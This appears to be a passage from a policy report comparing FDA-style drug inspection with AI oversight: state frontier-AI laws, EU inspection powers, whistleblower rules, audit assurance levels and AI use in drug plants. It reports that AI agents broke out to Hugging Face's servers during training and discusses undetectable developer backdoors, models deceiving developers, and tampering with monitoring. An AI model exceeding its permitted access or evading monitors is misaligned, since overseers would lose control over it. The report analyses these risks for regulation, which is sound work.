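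The objection therefore shows that a single check before release is not enough, and it strengthens the case for checks inside the company. Those checks would have to be much faster than the FDA's. The agents needed three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's servers, while a drug plant can go years between FDA inspections. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm even if nobody outside the company uses it. They want audits to cover internal use, with automated monitoring between audits. OpenAI now blocks its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic for misbehaviour. The rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes may be a closer comparison here than GMP, because they apply before anything leaves the building.

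### Which obstacles could research remove?

The gap between the training record and the model's behaviour is a scientific problem that research might solve, although two leading teams have turned away from the most ambitious version of that research for now. Research could also establish how well experiments on small models predict the results of large runs, which would make the single run matter even less. Building logs that neither staff nor agents can secretly alter is mostly an engineering problem. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund this kind of work, and the most advanced companies to test the results in early audits. Agents like those Chen and colleagues tested could speed up the work where success is easy to measure.

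Better screening should catch more poisoned data from outsiders, but it would not stop a developer from planting a backdoor itself. If the proofs that such backdoors can be undetectable extend to large models, testing alone will never solve that problem.

There will also still be no specification for a general-purpose model, because people disagree about what it should do and no experiment can settle that disagreement. Progress in AI will probably make the shortage of witnesses worse, because more capable agents replace more of the staff who might have noticed something wrong. Preventing harm before release is partly a technical problem of keeping agents contained. But legislators could decide whether inspectors may examine a model that the company never intends to sell, without waiting for research.

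## How much of drug inspection do AI laws and audit schemes already contain?

California, New York and Illinois already require large AI developers to consider the risks of using their own models internally, so these laws cover models that a developer never sells. But none of these states can send an official into a developer's offices to copy its logs. The European Union can, but only at premises inside the EU, and most leading developers train their models elsewhere.

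| | US drug rules | EU AI Act | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required records | Complete record of every batch | Technical documentation of training and testing | Published safety framework and a report on each model | The same, plus a yearly audit report |
| Independent quality control | Quality unit approves or rejects every batch | Quality management system for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | No independent check | Outside auditor once a year, from 2028 |
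| Right to enter and copy | Yes | Yes, inside the EU, for many AI systems | No | For the auditor only, and the developer may forbid copying |
| Unannounced visits | Yes | Allowed | No | No |
| False statements | Criminal offence | Fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Fine of up to $1 million; in New York, $3 million for repeat violations | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

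### What the state laws require

The three state laws cover much the same companies. They apply to developers of a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

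A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A state can seek a fine if the developer breaks its framework, even if nobody gets hurt, much as the FDA can act against a drug because of how the factory made it.

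But each developer writes its own framework. Drug manufacturers also write their own procedures, but those have to satisfy GMP. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final version of the RAISE Act, a developer that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

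The required records are much less detailed than a batch record. When a developer releases a model, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could supply all of this without identifying any dataset. Neither New York nor Illinois requires developers to keep checkpoints, a record of each training run or a log of every evaluation.

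Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The narrow definition of an incident covers certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a developer in the same position could argue that it had nothing to report. But a drug company has to alert the FDA within days when a batch on sale fails a test, even if the batch hasn't hurt a patient.

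New York and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales. By comparison, the drug maker Ranbaxy's false statements and adulterated drugs led to felony convictions and a $500 million settlement. The AI Now Institute complains that rich technology companies treat regulatory fines as a routine expense, and the fines in these two states are too small to change that.

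### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they have complied with its rules on safety frameworks. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise, describe any significant violations and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.

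The auditor gets access to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The FDA would treat a ban on copying as limiting the inspection. An AI developer has a stronger reason to restrict copying than a drug manufacturer does, since a stolen copy of a model's parameters could be very valuable and might be dangerous. Even so, an auditor who can't take copies will find it hard to spot contradictions between logs read months apart.

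The state sees less than the auditor does, because the developer sends it a copy of the report only after making the redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the full version, although the developer must keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Ranbaxy gave the FDA some of its consultants' audits only because the agency was holding back its new drugs, and Illinois has no comparable leverage over an AI developer.

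New York considered going as far as Illinois. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but the final law has neither. The office that enforces it can still write rules requiring more reporting.

### The EU's powers of entry

The EU's AI Act comes closer to drug regulation, but its requirements take effect in stages. Its most GMP-like rules apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems will need a quality management system with written procedures for testing, handling data and keeping records. They will have to state who is responsible for what, but they won't need a separate department with the power to stop a release. According to a European Parliament summary, the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone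 systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did so partly because the technical standards were late.

The delay did not affect general-purpose models. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). A developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give the AI Office that documentation on request. The office can also evaluate the model and request access to its source code.

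A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to report on a model's risks to the AI Office and, in many cases, to bring in independent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully covers deliberate misuse of AI systems and unintended behaviour by them, while the California and New York laws cover both only in part.

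The power to enter buildings also took effect on 2 August 2026, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). With some exceptions, this power covers AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials may enter the company's premises, examine and copy its records in any form, question staff and seal rooms or files. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The regulation also gives the AI Office the general powers of EU market inspectors, which include unannounced visits. The office can order a company to keep data it might otherwise delete, which could preserve the checkpoints and logs an inspector would need.

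These powers nearly match an FDA inspector's, but they stop at the EU's borders. European officials have no right to enter a data centre in Texas, so a developer that keeps them out has not obstructed an inspection. By contrast, an Indian tablet factory that turns the FDA away can lose its American market for that reason alone. The AI Office can still demand documents from a foreign developer, fine it for refusing, and restrict or withdraw a system from the European market. But it would have to rely on the records the company chose to send, as the FDA did when it reviewed factories remotely during the pandemic.

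Under an unusual rule, a company need not reply to a "simple request" for information from the AI Office, but the office can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the office demands the information by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete answer. The office can close a case if the company makes binding promises to comply, and reopen it if the company breaks them or supplied false information. The FDA often downgrades the severity of an inspection result after similar promises, so the power to reopen is important.

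### Protection for whistleblowers

Tips from employees exposed some of the worst drug frauds, so regulators lose one of the best sources of evidence when an AI law leaves out whistleblowers. New York's law leaves them out, while California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. In California, employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

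Illinois also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any officer or director accused in them. Employees can instead use the attorney general's hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these protections as stronger than California's, while DLA Piper describes them as carried over from California.

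Illinois's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data and notices forbidden material in it would probably not qualify, and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Dinesh Thakur, who exposed Ranbaxy, was not a safety officer either; he managed research information.

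In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. None of the three state laws offers whistleblowers a reward. Illinois puts the fines it collects into a state fund, so an AI company's employee there could not expect a settlement share like Thakur's.

### Four levels of audit

An audit can mean anything from two weeks of questioning a chatbot to years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of a report know how much the audit can prove. The estimates below are from January 2026, and the last two dates depend on large investments soon after.

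| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Rough cost | What could still go unnoticed | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, through a programming interface; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training logs, some training data, records of chip use; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
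| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice site visits | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits mainly find carelessness. At AAL-1 the auditor largely relies on what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations and checks that the tested model is the one in use, which should catch a developer that reports only its best scores. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 address deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues consider neither feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

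Drug inspectors look for fraud without such complete access. An FDA inspection may last only two weeks, far less than an AAL-2 audit, but American plants seldom know when to expect one. Brundage and colleagues reserve regular unannounced inspections for AAL-4, along with equipment that does not exist yet. But unannounced inspections need no new technology, and they do not explain why an AAL-2 auditor could not carry one out.

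They do borrow one of the FDA's most useful ideas by proposing that auditors assume the worst, as financial auditors may, when a company refuses access without a good reason. That would remove some of the advantage of hiding a bad record.

Current practice is mostly below AAL-1. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, sending questions to a model and reading the answers. This is like testing tablets without seeing the batch records. A few evaluators, mainly government institutes, had tried deeper access, such as reading a model's written reasoning or the company's internal documents. Some developers did not name their evaluators. Most assessments examined a model at one moment, and companies often updated it afterwards without letting anyone check it again.

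The Illinois law does not specify a level. Its audits could approach AAL-2, because the auditor must assess internal controls and see unredacted documents. But an auditor who wanted training logs or data would have to show that they were reasonably necessary to judge compliance with the developer's own framework. Developers also have little incentive to pay for a thorough audit, because the first fine for skipping the audit altogether is at most $1 million, about the price of an AAL-2 audit.

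### The argument over an FDA for AI

Proposals for an AI regulator modelled on the FDA were most popular in 2023. That year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI, and that independent audits be required. By July 2024 the AI Now Institute thought the United States was unlikely to require approval before release any time soon, because the political will had faded.

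The institute did not endorse a new agency, but it gave two reasons why the FDA has been effective. First, a company can't sell a new drug without the agency's permission, so it has a strong reason to cooperate beforehand. The FDA has less influence once the drug is on sale. Second, the approval process produces knowledge. Companies had little reason to find out how their medicines worked until a regulator demanded evidence, and AI developers may be in a similar position today.

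Critics object that approval would be slow and would protect the companies that can afford it. The institute quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call licensing a recipe for technological stagnation. It concedes that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition, that staff move back and forth between the agency and the industry, and that the agency depends on fees from companies and has to account to them for its budget.

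These objections are stronger against approval than against inspection. Most FDA factory inspections happen while the plant keeps selling its drugs, and an Illinois audit will not delay a model's release. The revenue threshold in the state laws spares small companies most of the cost. But without approval, regulators lose the FDA's strongest threat. If an inspector finds false records at an AI developer in New York, the state can seek a fine but can't block the developer's next model.

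Dependence on fees is harder to avoid. New York and Illinois will divide the cost of administering their laws among large developers. A compulsory levy gives a company less influence than a fee it pays when it wants something approved, but a regulator funded by only a few companies might still hesitate to upset them. The EU reclaims costs only from companies that have broken the rules, so its office needs public money for inspections that find no violations.

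Using private auditors instead would not remove the conflict. Brundage and colleagues favour them because governments struggle to hire enough experts, and because they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. But they also cite Enron and Wirecard, which committed fraud while auditors they paid were checking their accounts. They propose a non-profit body that would set standards for the auditors, subject to the government's final approval, and could strike off bad ones. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, takes a similar approach. DLA Piper reports that it would have the federal government license private verification organisations, which large developers would have to hire. Virginia has passed a law to study the idea.

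The federal government has moved closer to approval before release without creating an agency. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers training records or only tests of the finished model.

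### AI in drug factories

GMP already applies to AI in one place, inside drug factories. In April 2026 the FDA for the first time cited a manufacturer for improper reliance on AI, according to DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). The company had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records, and its quality unit had not properly reviewed them. It had also shipped drugs without validating the process. Staff told inspectors they had not known the law required validation, because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

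The FDA relied on its existing regulations on the quality unit and written procedures, so it did not need a new rule for this. A company may use AI to draft a record, but an authorised person in the quality unit must review and approve it.

The EU is writing specific rules in Annex 22, which was still a draft in November. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that the draft would allow a model to be used for critical decisions only if it has fixed parameters and always gives the same output for the same input. The manufacturer must set the passing score before testing the model, test it on data that was not used to develop it, and put it under change control. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau notes that this last requirement is awkward for most companies because they have never measured how often their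 staff make mistakes.

The draft excludes large language models, the kind behind chatbots, from critical uses. Drug companies objected, and in the summer of 2026 EMA held a two-day workshop on whether safeguards could make such models acceptable. Drapeau doubts that technical safeguards will be enough and expects the final decision to stay with a qualified person. He admits that this person's job will be demanding, because a reviewer sees only the finished text, which sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

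His other objections concern records the drug company doesn't have. A manufacturer that rents a language model over the internet can't show that its test questions were absent from the training data, because it has never seen that data. It also can't keep the model under change control if the developer can alter the parameters without telling the manufacturer. Both problems would be much easier to solve if AI developers kept training records that an outsider could check and gave customers a hash of the model they were using.
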